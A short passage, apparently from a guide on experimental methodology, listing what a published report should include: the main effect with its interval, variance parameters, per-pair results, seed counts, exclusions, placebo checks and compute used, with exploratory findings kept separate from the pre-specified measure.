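The published report should include the average difference with its interval, the values of σ, s and ρ from the main experiment, and the result for every pair. It should also include the planned and actual numbers of seeds, any exclusions, the placebo results, the result of the early test and the total GPU-hours. Results for other questions or checkpoints belong in a separate list of exploratory findings. Banaei and colleagues make this distinction by naming the one measure they specified in advance and describing all their other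 analyses as exploratory.
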